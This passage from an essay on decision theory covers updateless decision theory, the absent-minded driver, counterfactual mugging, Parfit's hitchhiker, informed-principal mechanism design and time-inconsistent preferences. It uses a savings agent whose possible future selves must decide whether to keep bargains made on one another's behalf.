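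An agent can avoid much of this dispute by deciding early enough. Oesterheld imagines a causal decision theorist who learns one morning that someone will copy them atom by atom overnight, and that they and the copies will play against one another the next day. Once the copies exist, no player can influence another, so all will defect. But the theorist's choices today affect every player tomorrow, so they should spend the day making themselves into someone who cooperates, by self-hypnosis if necessary. The savings agent is in the same position with the scientist and the musician, as long as the patron has not yet judged its character.

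### When the selves have different information

Hofstadter's friends all received the same letter, but the scientist and the musician will have had different experiences. Even if they reason in exactly the same way, their different information can lead them to act differently.

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, devised a simple case in which this matters. An experimenter makes two copies of an agent, tells one that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. Each copy wins $10 if they choose differently, and nothing if they choose alike. The copies have the same goals and reason in the same way.

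In the first version of Dai's theory, UDT 1.0, an agent that has seen its number looks for the single act with the highest expected utility, judged from its perspective before it saw the number. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A to B. If they both break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and win nothing. If each assumes that the other will make the same choice, each expects to lose either way. They could still win if copy 1 believed that copy 2 would choose B, and copy 2 believed that copy 1 would choose A, but those beliefs would need an explanation.

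Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, has the agent choose a policy first and look at its number afterwards. There are four policies:

| Copy 1's act | Copy 2's act | Each wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For every policy *f*, the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*),

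where the sum runs over the possible courses of events *E*, M is the probability of *E* if the agent adopts *f*, and U is the utility of *E*. It picks the policy with the highest total and then does whatever that policy prescribes for the information it has received. Two policies tie for best here, but the tie is now harmless. The calculation does not depend on the number, so both copies do exactly the same calculation and break the tie in the same way. If they settle on the second row, copy 1 plays A and copy 2 plays B.

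Choosing a policy also avoids settling for a poor equilibrium. In an example from the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, two people in separate rooms win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Someone who expects the other to press 1 does best by pressing 1, so both could press 1 and win only $100. An agent that compares whole policies sees that both pressing 2 is better.

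The symmetry assumption should therefore be that all the selves follow the same policy, which can assign them different actions. Suppose the patron changes the scheme and adds 50 units only if exactly one of the agent's possible selves would give up 20. If the scientist assumes that the musician would act as it does, it expects to gain nothing either way. But the agent can adopt a policy under which only one of them would give up the units. If only the scientist would, the agent expects 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 units. If only the musician would, it expects 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30 = 42. The second policy is better because the musician is less likely to arrive, and both selves can work this out.

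Dai's copies can more easily assume that they all reason alike, because they want the same thing. The scientist and the musician would rank policies differently if each used its own values. They can only be sure of reaching the same policy if they both evaluate policies as the present agent would, with the weights it chose.

### The absent-minded driver

Even an agent whose selves share all their goals and information may find that its plan looks wrong once it starts to carry the plan out. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who sits in a bar at midnight and plans the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. Beyond the second exit there is only a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and at an exit the driver will not remember having passed another.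 The driver may not use notes or other reminders.

A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. Tossing a coin at each exit is better, with an expected payoff of 1.25. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the expected payoff is

*p*² × 1 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now the driver comes to an exit. With this plan, they reach the second exit on two trips out of three, so three fifths of all arrivals are at the first exit. If the driver can choose a new probability *p* for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is

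0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × [*p* + 4(1 − *p*)] = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*².

The best value of *p* is now 1/3, so the driver would like to change the plan, despite having learned nothing unexpected and wanting the same things as before. Yet a driver who used 1/3 from the start would expect a payoff of only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only plan the driver would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

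Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no paradox. They think the driver at one exit decides only what to do there. The driver will reason the same way at the other exit, but cannot control the choice made there from here. Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) adopts this approach for games with forgetful players.

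In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver who departs from the plan at one exit should not take this as evidence about what he will do at the other, where the circumstances will be identical. This is a fair question to ask anyone who relies on the symmetry assumption. Hofstadter's players treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices, while Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver treats the choice at the other exit as fixed.

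But letting the two choices change together also causes a problem. If the driver uses the same *p* everywhere and averages over all arrivals at an exit, the result is (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023) defends this answer and argues that any other exposes the driver to a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Commenters on a LessWrong post by Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, had found the same number and objected that it counts some trips twice, since a trip that reaches both exits includes two arrivals but pays only once. If no one offers the driver such bets, this answer yields 1.28 on average, while the original plan yields 1.33.

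| Plan | Probability of continuing | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Best at the start | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Milano and Perea | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Never revised at an exit | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Revised once, then used throughout | 1/3 | 1.00 |

Dai's solution is for the driver to remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out, without needing to know the probability of being at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also think sticking to the plan is the right rule of conduct, although they have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict. This rule seems enough for selves with a common goal. A driver who recomputes the plan loses nothing by ignoring which exit they might be at, and every alternative does worse over the whole trip.

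The case also shows that an agent can do worse when it cannot tell its selves apart. The economist Itzhak Gilboa models the driver as two agents, each equally likely to face the first exit. If one always exits and the other always continues, the expected payoff is 2, because half the time the one who continues comes first and the trip ends at home. The real driver cannot assign the two agents different actions without something like Dai's numbers to tell them apart.

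### Copies who may not share goals

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) treats the driver's problem as one of a family in which an agent does not know which of several copies it is. Its main example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday however it lands. If it landed tails, they then erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether, when she wakes, she should think the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

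Armstrong asks instead what she should do. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose all her money goes to a single cause. If her policy is to buy at a price of *x* pounds, she gains 1 − *x* twice after tails and loses *x* once after heads. The expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2,

so she should buy below £2/3. If she cares about the average welfare of her waking selves, the two purchases after tails count as one. The expected gain is then ½ − *x*, and she should buy only below £1/2. Her selves reason identically in both cases, and the right policy still depends on how much they care about each other.

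To extend this to non-identical agents, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true when both believe it. If two identical players of the prisoner's dilemma believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes their belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, which makes their belief false. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility on that basis.

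This makes the symmetry assumption partly a matter of choice. If the scientist and the musician both accept that they will decide alike, they will both pay, and their belief will be correct. But the assumption that each decides independently is also self-confirming, and Armstrong sees causal decision theory as accepting that linking. So neither self can discover by reasoning alone which of the two situations it is in. Armstrong notes that a common ancestor of the agents would want them all to accept every linking that lets them cooperate. The savings agent is such an ancestor, and before its selves diverge it can try to give both of them the more useful belief, that they will decide alike.

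Armstrong does not claim that his theory is ideal. He thinks superrationality breaks down for agents who are not identical, or do not know that they are, because they may disagree about who should get most of the gains. Such agents need a fair way to divide the gains, which his theory does not provide. The patron offers both selves the same terms, so this problem hardly arises in that example. It would arise if the patron asked the scientist for 20 units and the musician for 40.

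### Where the assumption breaks down

The assumption can hold despite many differences between the scientist and the musician, as long as those differences don't change how each reasons about the scheme. Oesterheld points out that a copy will still decide the same way if it is better at basketball or reads its instructions in another font. Different values need not matter either, since people with very different aims can use the same decision theory.

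Ten years of reflection could easily do that. If the scientist pays because it accepts Hofstadter's argument, its choice is evidence only about selves who would also accept that argument. The musician may have come to accept causal decision theory instead. Suppose each self has a 10 per cent chance every year of abandoning the agent's present way of reasoning, independently of the other. A scientist who still reasons that way should then think there is only a 0.35 chance that the musician would too after ten years. If a musician who had changed would decide independently of the scientist, the gap between *a* and *b* is also 0.35, and paying is worthwhile only if the gap is more than 0.4. At 8 per cent a year, the gap is 0.43 and paying is just worthwhile.

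An agent cannot ensure that its later selves will reason as it does just by resolving to keep its method. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property of an agent does not generally survive self-modification by itself, and that whether it lasts depends on the agent's other properties. A self that reasons in terms of policies will stop doing so if it comes to think that policies are superstition. Whether the agent should want to prevent such a change is a separate question, since the later self may be wiser.

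Unequal computing power can also lead selves who agree on the method to choose different policies. With two acts and twenty possible situations, there are more than a million policies to compare, so a self with less time may stop early and settle for a different one. Even a small difference in procedure can make coordination fail. In Dai's case, suppose copy 1 finds the policy "1 plays A, 2 plays B" and stops, while copy 2 finds "1 plays B, 2 plays A" and stops. Both policies are optimal, but both copies play A and win nothing. Selves can reduce the risk by considering only policies simple enough for the weakest of them to find. The savings agent, unlike the driver, can also work out the policy now and write it down.

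The last threat comes from what a self learns about its own position. The scientist might reason that, ideally, musicians would pay and scientists would refuse. In Oesterheld's version, a player called Dennis decides that everyone should cooperate unless their name is Dennis. Another player, Dana, has the same reason to make an exception for Dana. The musician would likewise exempt musicians, so the two selves reason alike in a sense, but both refuse and neither gains. The scheme in which only the musician pays is different, because the agent chose it before it knew which self it would become.

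Information about the counterpart is just as harmful. Once the patron has told the scientist what the musician would have done, the scientist can learn nothing more about the musician from its own choice, and it does better to refuse to pay. If the patron routinely told each self about the other, neither would be willing to pay. Oesterheld concludes that players in such games should commit in advance to ignore such information.

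In some bargains, the selves do not face matching choices. In counterfactual mugging, only the self that loses the coin toss has to decide whether to pay. The winner has nothing to decide, so however alike the two selves are, the loser cannot treat its own decision to pay as evidence that the winner makes the same choice.

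## Will the self that loses by the bargain keep it?

The self that loses the toss in counterfactual mugging knows that it has no counterpart facing the same choice, that nobody will repay it, and that the self that stood to gain from its willingness to pay does not exist. The case is the hardest test for a bargain among possible selves because none of the usual reasons for keeping an agreement applies.

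### Counterfactual mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

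½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying costs you $100 and changes nothing else.

The policy of paying is worth having even if Omega is a poor predictor. If Omega is right with probability *q*, someone who would pay expects 5,000*q* − 50 dollars and someone who would refuse expects 5,000(1 − *q*), so paying is better when *q* is above 0.505. Paying can also be the better policy when the coin is heavily biased toward tails. If tails has probability *p* and Omega never errs, paying is better when 10,000(1 − *p*) is more than 100*p*, or when *p* is below about 0.99. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of tails would still gain $405 on average by binding itself to pay before Omega makes its prediction.

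Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You first hear of the game after the toss, so you could not have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. You will never meet Omega again. And if the universe has many branches, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics holds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so there are almost no richer versions of you elsewhere whose gain could justify your loss.

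A commenter on the post offers a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them will win $10,000. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. Two readers thought you should pay him, one because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you may want Bob's help again, and he would probably have given you the prize whether or not you were the sort of person who repays him. These features, which Nesov's case lacks, may be why we feel we owe Bob the money.

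### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a similar problem, with one important difference. Your car breaks down in the desert at night. The only driver who passes will take you home for a reward, but you cannot pay until you get there, and you cannot lie convincingly. Once you are home, you will gain nothing by paying. If you expect to refuse for that reason, the driver will see it in your face and leave you behind.

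As in Nesov's case, the benefit no longer depends on the payment by the time it is due. But the self that pays the driver is also the self the driver rescued. If the driver never misjudges anyone, people who would refuse to pay never get home, so a hitchhiker who has got home has no reason to wish they were one of them. The loser of Omega's toss does have a reason to wish they were someone who would refuse, because they would then keep the $100. The hitchhiker has also made a promise to a person who helped them, while Omega's loser has promised nothing and received nothing.

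The contrast is weaker if the driver makes mistakes, because a refuser whom the driver misjudges gets home without paying and ends up better off than a traveller who paid. Paying is still the better policy by a wide margin. If a rescue is worth $1 million to you and the reward is $1,000, paying is better whenever the driver's judgement is even slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

The scientist whom the patron asks for 20 units falls between these two cases. If both selves would pay, the scientist gains overall, so it resembles the hitchhiker. But it would gain more if only the musician would have paid. The scientist can dismiss that possibility if it accepts the symmetry assumption, but if it rejects it, it is in much the same position as Omega's loser.

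### The argument for paying

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that an agent should choose a policy and then act on it, even when the act looks bad at the time. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can release a computer virus that will cost him and an artificial agent trading on the stock market $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million. He predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly and will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides what to do only after the virus is out will pay, because $100 million is less than $150 million. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the blackmailer will predict this and not release the virus.

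They also argue more generally that, judged in advance, choosing a policy is never worse than deciding after each observation, and is sometimes better. An agent that chooses among policies can always pick the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, and it can also pick policies that an agent deciding only after observing cannot follow.

The blackmail example supports paying Omega only indirectly. With a perfect predictor, an agent with the right policy never suffers the consequences of refusing the blackmailer, but in Nesov's case such an agent loses $100 half the time. The general argument does cover this case, but only because it rests on judging the policy in advance, and the losing self can ask why it should still judge the policy that way.

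A commenter on Nesov's post tries to answer that question. Suppose Omega instead tells you it would have given you $10,000, but predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays. Since this outcome was as likely as being asked for $100, you should want to be that sort of person, and being one means paying when Omega asks. Another reader objects that the two possibilities are no longer equally likely, because the coin has landed. The first commenter's reasoning is sound for anyone who doesn't yet know the result, including everyone who reads about the case and decides now what they would do.

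Someone who rejects updateless choice can still bind themselves in advance, but this does not always lead them to act as an updateless agent would. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a blackmailer who relies on an old copy of the agent's program. The agent could still change itself before he decides whether to attack, but if it follows causal decision theory it will not, because a change made today cannot affect the old copy. Similarly, suppose the patron will judge the savings agent next year from a school report written when the agent was twelve. A causal decision theorist sees no point in committing itself now to pay, because the report is already written. An agent that accepts updateless choice would pay anyway, because it expects the patron to have correctly inferred its way of reasoning from the report.

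### The argument for refusing

Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In another of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug even though he then acts irrationally. In the same way, an agent may have good reason to become someone who pays Omega but no good reason to hand over the money.

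If the agent has a fixed disposition to keep the bargain, it will keep it whether or not we call the act rational. The argument matters more for an agent that can still reconsider. Even if that agent was wise to want to keep the bargain, it will do so only if it accepts that its earlier judgement should settle what it does now.

Armstrong argues that an agent that loses Omega's coin toss and refuses to pay has no reason to change its mind. A causal decision theorist who sees Newcomb's problem coming can make money by changing how it decides, which suggests that its theory was flawed, but the loser of the toss cannot make money by changing. In Armstrong's view, a loser who had never thought of binding itself was simply lucky.

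But an agent that accepts updateless choice will not change its mind either. It judges its payment by the value of the policy, and it knew that the policy might leave it $100 poorer. Armstrong's point therefore shows that refusing is stable, but not whether paying is a mistake. The two agents agree on every fact about the case but disagree about whether to judge the act by the prospects before the toss or after it, and each can defend its answer only from its own standpoint.

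Armstrong's exception for simulations avoids this standoff. Suppose that whenever the coin lands heads, Omega predicts your choice by running an exact simulation of you being asked for $100. When you are asked, you are equally likely to be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. If you pay, you have a half chance of losing $100 and a half chance of getting the real you $10,000. As long as you care about the real you even if you are the simulation, paying is worth $4,950 on average at the moment you do it, and the person who may benefit exists. Armstrong came to reject his earlier view that it should not matter whether Omega simulates people or predicts them in some other way. The exception does not help the scientist, because the patron only judges character.

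Another objection is that the best policy depends on which beings one expects to meet. A commenter on Nesov's post describes No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability *n* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − *n*) and a policy of refusing has one of $10,000*n*, so paying is better only if *n* is below about 0.33.

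Nesov replies that the commitment is to pay only in the situation he described, and another defender adds that once Omega has appeared, we know we are dealing with Omega. An updateless agent cannot use the second reply, because it is supposed to use the probabilities it had earlier. It can say instead that it never had any particular reason to expect No-mega. Still, the objection shows that updateless choice is only as good as those earlier probabilities. An agent that gave them little thought may pay because of a policy that was never worth having.

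### Deals that nobody made

An agent cannot bind itself before it exists, as Armstrong pointed out with the example of someone who might have been born with other values. He adds that even if an ideal decision theory required such an agent to honour the deal, humans, who are not ideal agents, would not have to.

The savings agent exists today and can bind its later selves. But suppose the agent first thinks about the patron's scheme after it has become a scientist. An earlier self could have agreed to pay, and it would have been wise to do so, but it never did. Should the scientist act as if the earlier self had agreed?

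Wei Dai raised a question of this kind in 2014 about the imaginary parliament, in which far-sighted delegates could trade influence in a small universe for influence in a vast one. Dai's own delegates had never made such a deal, and Dai asked whether to behave as if they had. That would mean no longer caring about wasted resources in a universe as small as ours seems to be.

Dai still cared about them, and when a reader asked what was wrong with the argument, Dai had no specific objection, only the general doubts that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that updateless decision theory might be mistaken, and that nobody knew what its mathematics implied for human beings. In 2018 Dai restated the argument in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* and wrote that "for various reasons" a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, might not accept it. Dai suggested that such a person could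 look for larger stakes elsewhere, such as in richer universes that may be running simulations of ours.

Another reason for doubt is that, for almost any sacrifice, we can imagine an offer that would have justified promising it in advance. If someone had offered the agent a million units yesterday to empty its research fund today, it should have agreed. Nobody made that offer, and the scientist has no reason to empty the fund. Anyone who wants to honour deals that were never made therefore needs a way to tell which ones count.

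One test is whether anyone would really have delivered the other side of the bargain. Omega would have paid on heads, and the patron does add 50 units if it judges that the musician would have paid. In Dai's case no outsider makes a prediction. The far-sighted delegates gain only if the same person, on finding that the universe was vast, would have given them more influence. That requires the person to reason the same way in both situations and to be able to do what the deal requires. One reader doubted that the person would be able to, because people who make huge sacrifices for the far future may become less able to work for it. If the person in the vast universe could not have kept the deal, the person in the small one gets nothing in return for what they give up.

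### When other people do not know which self has arrived

Economists have studied a case where an existing party does have a selfish reason to compromise with the selves it might have been. As with Harsanyi and Selten's negotiators, only one of the party's possible types is real, and the other parties do not know which.

Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, considers someone who sets the rules for a group while holding private information. The rules this person prefers may depend on that information, but choosing them on that basis would reveal it. To keep it secret, the person has to propose the same rules whatever the information is. The rules must therefore be a compromise that all the person's possible types, each with different information, could accept.

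Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, discuss a job market in which such a compromise may or may not hold. In a version with simple numbers, a worker knows whether they will produce 1 unit or 2 for an employer, who thinks there is a 0.4 chance of 2. Both types can ask for an easy task at a wage of 1.4, their average output. The productive worker can instead ask for a wage of 2 and offer to do a harder task that is of no extra use to the employer. The harder task costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. An unproductive worker who made this offer would be left with 1, no more than they would get by admitting their type, so the employer can believe that the offer comes from a productive worker.

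The productive worker gets 1.5 from the hard task and 1.4 from the compromise, and so rejects the compromise. The employer then infers that anyone who asks for the easy task is unproductive and pays them 1. Before learning their type, the worker would have expected 1.4 from the compromise and only 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 without it. A worker who learns they are productive therefore rejects a bargain they would have accepted beforehand. If the employer thought the worker was productive with probability 0.6 instead of 0.4, the average wage would be 1.6, and the productive worker would prefer the compromise. Mylovanov and Tröger propose a general solution for such problems, and here it selects whichever arrangement the productive worker prefers.

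Concealment could also give a self reason to keep the bargain in the savings example. Suppose the agent keeps its 100 units in cash until it has become a scientist. A foundation then offers to add 200 units if it cannot tell from the proposed division which self is asking. A scientist who asks for everything to go to research reveals which self it is and has only its own 100 units. If both selves would propose a 60/40 division, the scientist gets 180 units for research. It therefore has a purely selfish reason to send the other 120 units to music, even though the musician does not exist.

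The musician would also have to find the proposal acceptable. If the musician could do better by revealing itself, the foundation would know that anyone who proposed 60/40 was a scientist. Each self can get 100 units alone, so the musician's 40 per cent must come to at least 100. This requires the foundation to add at least 150, compared with 100 for an even division. The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 may have determined the terms, but they do not help to make them hold, because once a self has arrived, it compares its own share with what it could get by breaking away.

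Myerson's model also has only one real self, so the absence of the others does not by itself defeat a bargain. The other selves matter in that model because someone else still thinks they might be real. But when the patron asks the scientist for 20 units, the patron knows it is dealing with the scientist, who therefore has nothing to hide.

### Whether informed parties would replace the rule

Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which the best plan beforehand is a poor one for a particular type of trader. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own. Myerson calls the seller at $0 and the buyer at $100 "weak", because they would trade at more prices, and the other two types "strong". A mediator asks both traders for their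 values and then recommends a price or no trade. Two weak traders always trade at $50, and two strong ones never trade. The table shows three plans for when a weak trader meets a strong one.

| Chance of trade | Weak trader's gain if they trade | Strong type expects | Weak type expects | Average before types are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | $20 | $0 | $33.33 | $16.67 |
| 5/8 | $10 | $3.13 | $28.13 | $15.63 |
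| 1/2 | $0 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $15.00 |

The mediator cannot make trade certain in the first plan, because weak traders would then pretend to be strong to get a better price. If the probability of trade is 5/6, a weak seller expects $33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth, so it gains nothing by lying.

Traders who do not yet know their types prefer the first plan. A strong trader prefers the last, and Myerson's extension of the Nash bargaining rule to parties with private information also selects it. But a strong trader can still accept the first plan, since it never has to trade at a loss. Myerson requires that no plan leave a party below its fallback once that party knows its position. Omega's bargain fails this requirement because the loser ends up $100 below its fallback. Under the requirement, Omega can't ask for anything on tails, and the agent must do without a policy worth $4,950.

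A plan that meets Myerson's requirements may still not last. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) call a rule efficient if no other workable rule is better for everyone. They give an example in which the parties, each knowing their own type, might unanimously reject an efficient rule. They call a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection, and they prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

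When only one self exists, its vote alone is enough for unanimity. If the savings agent could still move its money, a scientist who arrived would replace any division with one that gave everything to research, and a musician would give everything to music. The only rule that would last gives all the money to whichever self arrives, so the selves would have no bargain.

The result changes if an outsider, the patron, also has a vote. The patron wants the 20 units, so the two of them would never unanimously drop the rule that the scientist pays. But durability protects a rule only from being replaced by agreement. The scientist can still break the rule unless something holds the scientist to it.

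The agent can arrange today for the losing self to keep the bargain. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) examines how the limits of contracting depend on whether parties commit themselves before or after they learn their private information. The savings agent has not yet learned which self it will be, so it can deposit more than 20 units with a third party now. The self that arrives forfeits the deposit if it refuses to pay, so refusing costs it more than paying.

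The deposit must be larger if a refusal might go unnoticed. If the third party would detect only half of refusals, the agent must stake more than 40 units. In an example from Myerson's lecture, a manager can secretly gain 30 by abusing their position, which lowers a project's chance of success from 1/2 to 1/4. The investors see only whether the project succeeds. To keep the manager honest, they must make success worth at least 120 more to the manager than failure, four times the gain from the abuse.

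### When the losing self has reason to keep the bargain

The bargain is self-enforcing if, knowing which self it is, the losing self still does at least as well by keeping it. That can happen when:

- another party does not know which self has arrived, and breaking the bargain would reveal it at a cost;
- the self may be a simulation whose answer decides what a real self that it cares about will receive;
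- other people will reward it for paying or punish it for refusing, including through its reputation;
- it does not know what its counterpart would have done, and it accepts its own choice as strong enough evidence about that.

The bargain depends on commitment when the later self would rather refuse, but an earlier self has put up a deposit or formed a character that the later self cannot easily change. For a causal decision theorist, making such a commitment is worthwhile only before the other party gathers the evidence for its prediction.

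Keeping the bargain depends on accepting updateless choice even when the losing self knows its position, is free to refuse and can expect nothing in return. Omega's loser faces these conditions, and so does the scientist once the patron has revealed what the musician would have done. If the earlier self never agreed to the deal, the losing self also needs a reason to honour that deal rather than one of the many others the earlier self might have made.

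## Trust between successive selves

Successive selves can earn or lose one another's trust because later ones remember what earlier ones resolved and did. If someone resolves on Sunday to get up early on Monday, Monday's self will exist and remember the resolution, and Tuesday's self will remember whether Monday's got up. The loser of Omega's coin toss, by contrast, pays for the sake of a self that never exists.

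### How a preference reverses

The person described earlier divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of years until it comes, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. This person can have 60 units or, a year later, 100. The table compares the values of the two rewards as they get closer.

| Years until the smaller reward | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 8.3 |
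| 2 | 20 | 25 |
| 1 | 30 | 33.3 |
| ½ | 40 | 40 |
| 0 | 60 | 50 |

The preference reverses when the smaller reward is half a year away. Delaying a reward by a year halves its value if it was due today, but reduces its value by only a twelfth if it was due in ten years.

Strotz thought most of us are born discounting in roughly this way. He noticed that people often begin a sentence with "I resolve, starting next", and that dealers sold used cars with no payment due for two months. In his view, parents and social pressure teach most people to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate, and binges occur when the original pattern returns.

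In a simpler model of the same weakness, you count the present double and all later times equally. *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, by Gold, illustrates it with an example from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. You have four weeks to write a report. Writing it will take one Saturday night, and you will miss that night's film. The four films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units, in that order. On the first Saturday, you count missing that night's film as a loss of 6, double its value, and missing the next week's as a loss of 5, so you put off the report. You put it off again the next week, when you compare 10 with 8, and the week after, when you compare 16 with 13. You end up missing the best film, although before the first Saturday you would have chosen to miss the worst.

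### Binding later selves, or planning around them

One of Strotz's two remedies is to precommit. You could tear up the first week's ticket, or bet a colleague a large sum that you will finish the report that night. Strotz saw the same motive in people who joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid too little interest to be worth joining otherwise.

His other remedy is consistent planning, in which you choose the best plan among those your later selves will follow. You foresee that on the third Saturday you would put off the report and miss the best film. On the second Saturday you would therefore write it, since missing that night's film counts as a loss of 10 and missing the last one as a loss of 13. On the first Saturday you can rely on this, so you go out. You miss a film worth 5 instead of the one worth 13.

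He and Zhou (2021) mention in *Who Are I* that in some problems with an immediate reward, people who foresee their own impatience do worse in the long run than people who don't. Suppose you have a single free ticket to use on one of the four films. Someone naive plans to wait for the best film but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 that night beats half of 13. Someone who foresees giving in would use the ticket on the second Saturday, because 5 that night beats half of 8. Since they foresee that too, they use the ticket on the first Saturday, because 3 that night beats half of 5.

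A consistent planner may even get an outcome that all their selves like less than another. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, describes someone who would like one biscuit with their coffee, would rather have none than two, and knows that after the first they will want a second. Since they can't expect to stop at one, they have none, though even the self that would have wanted a second biscuit prefers one to none.

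People could solve the problem by binding themselves, but they seem to do so less than the theory suggests. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, finds little evidence outside the laboratory that people seek commitment, apart from informal devices such as New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, point out that someone can give extra weight to the present without wanting commitment. They may not foresee the problem, or may value the freedom to change plans more than protection from temptation.

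Precommitment also lets one self overrule another, and it is not obvious which should win. Strotz compares the question to weighing one person's utility against another's. He would trust someone to decide how much to save over the rest of their life if the decision took effect only after a couple of years. All the dates in that choice are distant, so the pull of the present doesn't distort it.

### Resolute choice

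Edward McClennen thought that an agent's selves could do better by cooperating. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". In the biscuit case, the selves would agree on one biscuit, and the tempted self would stop after eating it, without a bet or an empty packet to hold it back.

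Jaffray shows that an agent may need such an arrangement even if its tastes never change. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. The agent dislikes bets with unknown odds and must choose between two offers before the toss:

- The fixed bet pays 1 unit for certain, and another 100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
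- The flexible offer lets the agent choose a bet after the toss. It can bet 100 on red, or it can bet 100 on black after heads or yellow after tails and receive 2 units for certain as well.

The agent's favourite plan is to take the flexible offer and bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. Before the toss, this plan has a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow, and it pays 1 unit more than the fixed bet in every case. But once the coin has landed heads, the plan requires a bet on black alone, at unknown odds, and the agent switches to red. If it foresees this switch, it takes the fixed bet and ends up 1 unit poorer, whatever happens, than if it had followed the plan. A resolute agent takes the flexible offer and follows the plan after the toss.

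Jaffray asks why the selves should cooperate, and suggests it helps that they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. They do share interests, but it is mostly the later selves who know the intentions of the earlier ones. Tonight's self may remember exactly what this morning's self intended, while this morning's self could only guess what tonight's would do. As Gold notes, people are not good at predicting their future preferences.

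The selves might begin with a smaller commitment, which Jaffray calls justifiable choice. Each self promises to take only steps that belong to at least one good plan, where a plan is bad if another would do at least as well whatever happens and better in some cases. This stops anyone from draining the agent's money through a cycle of trades. But the selves may still end up with a bad plan, because steps from different good plans can combine into a bad one.

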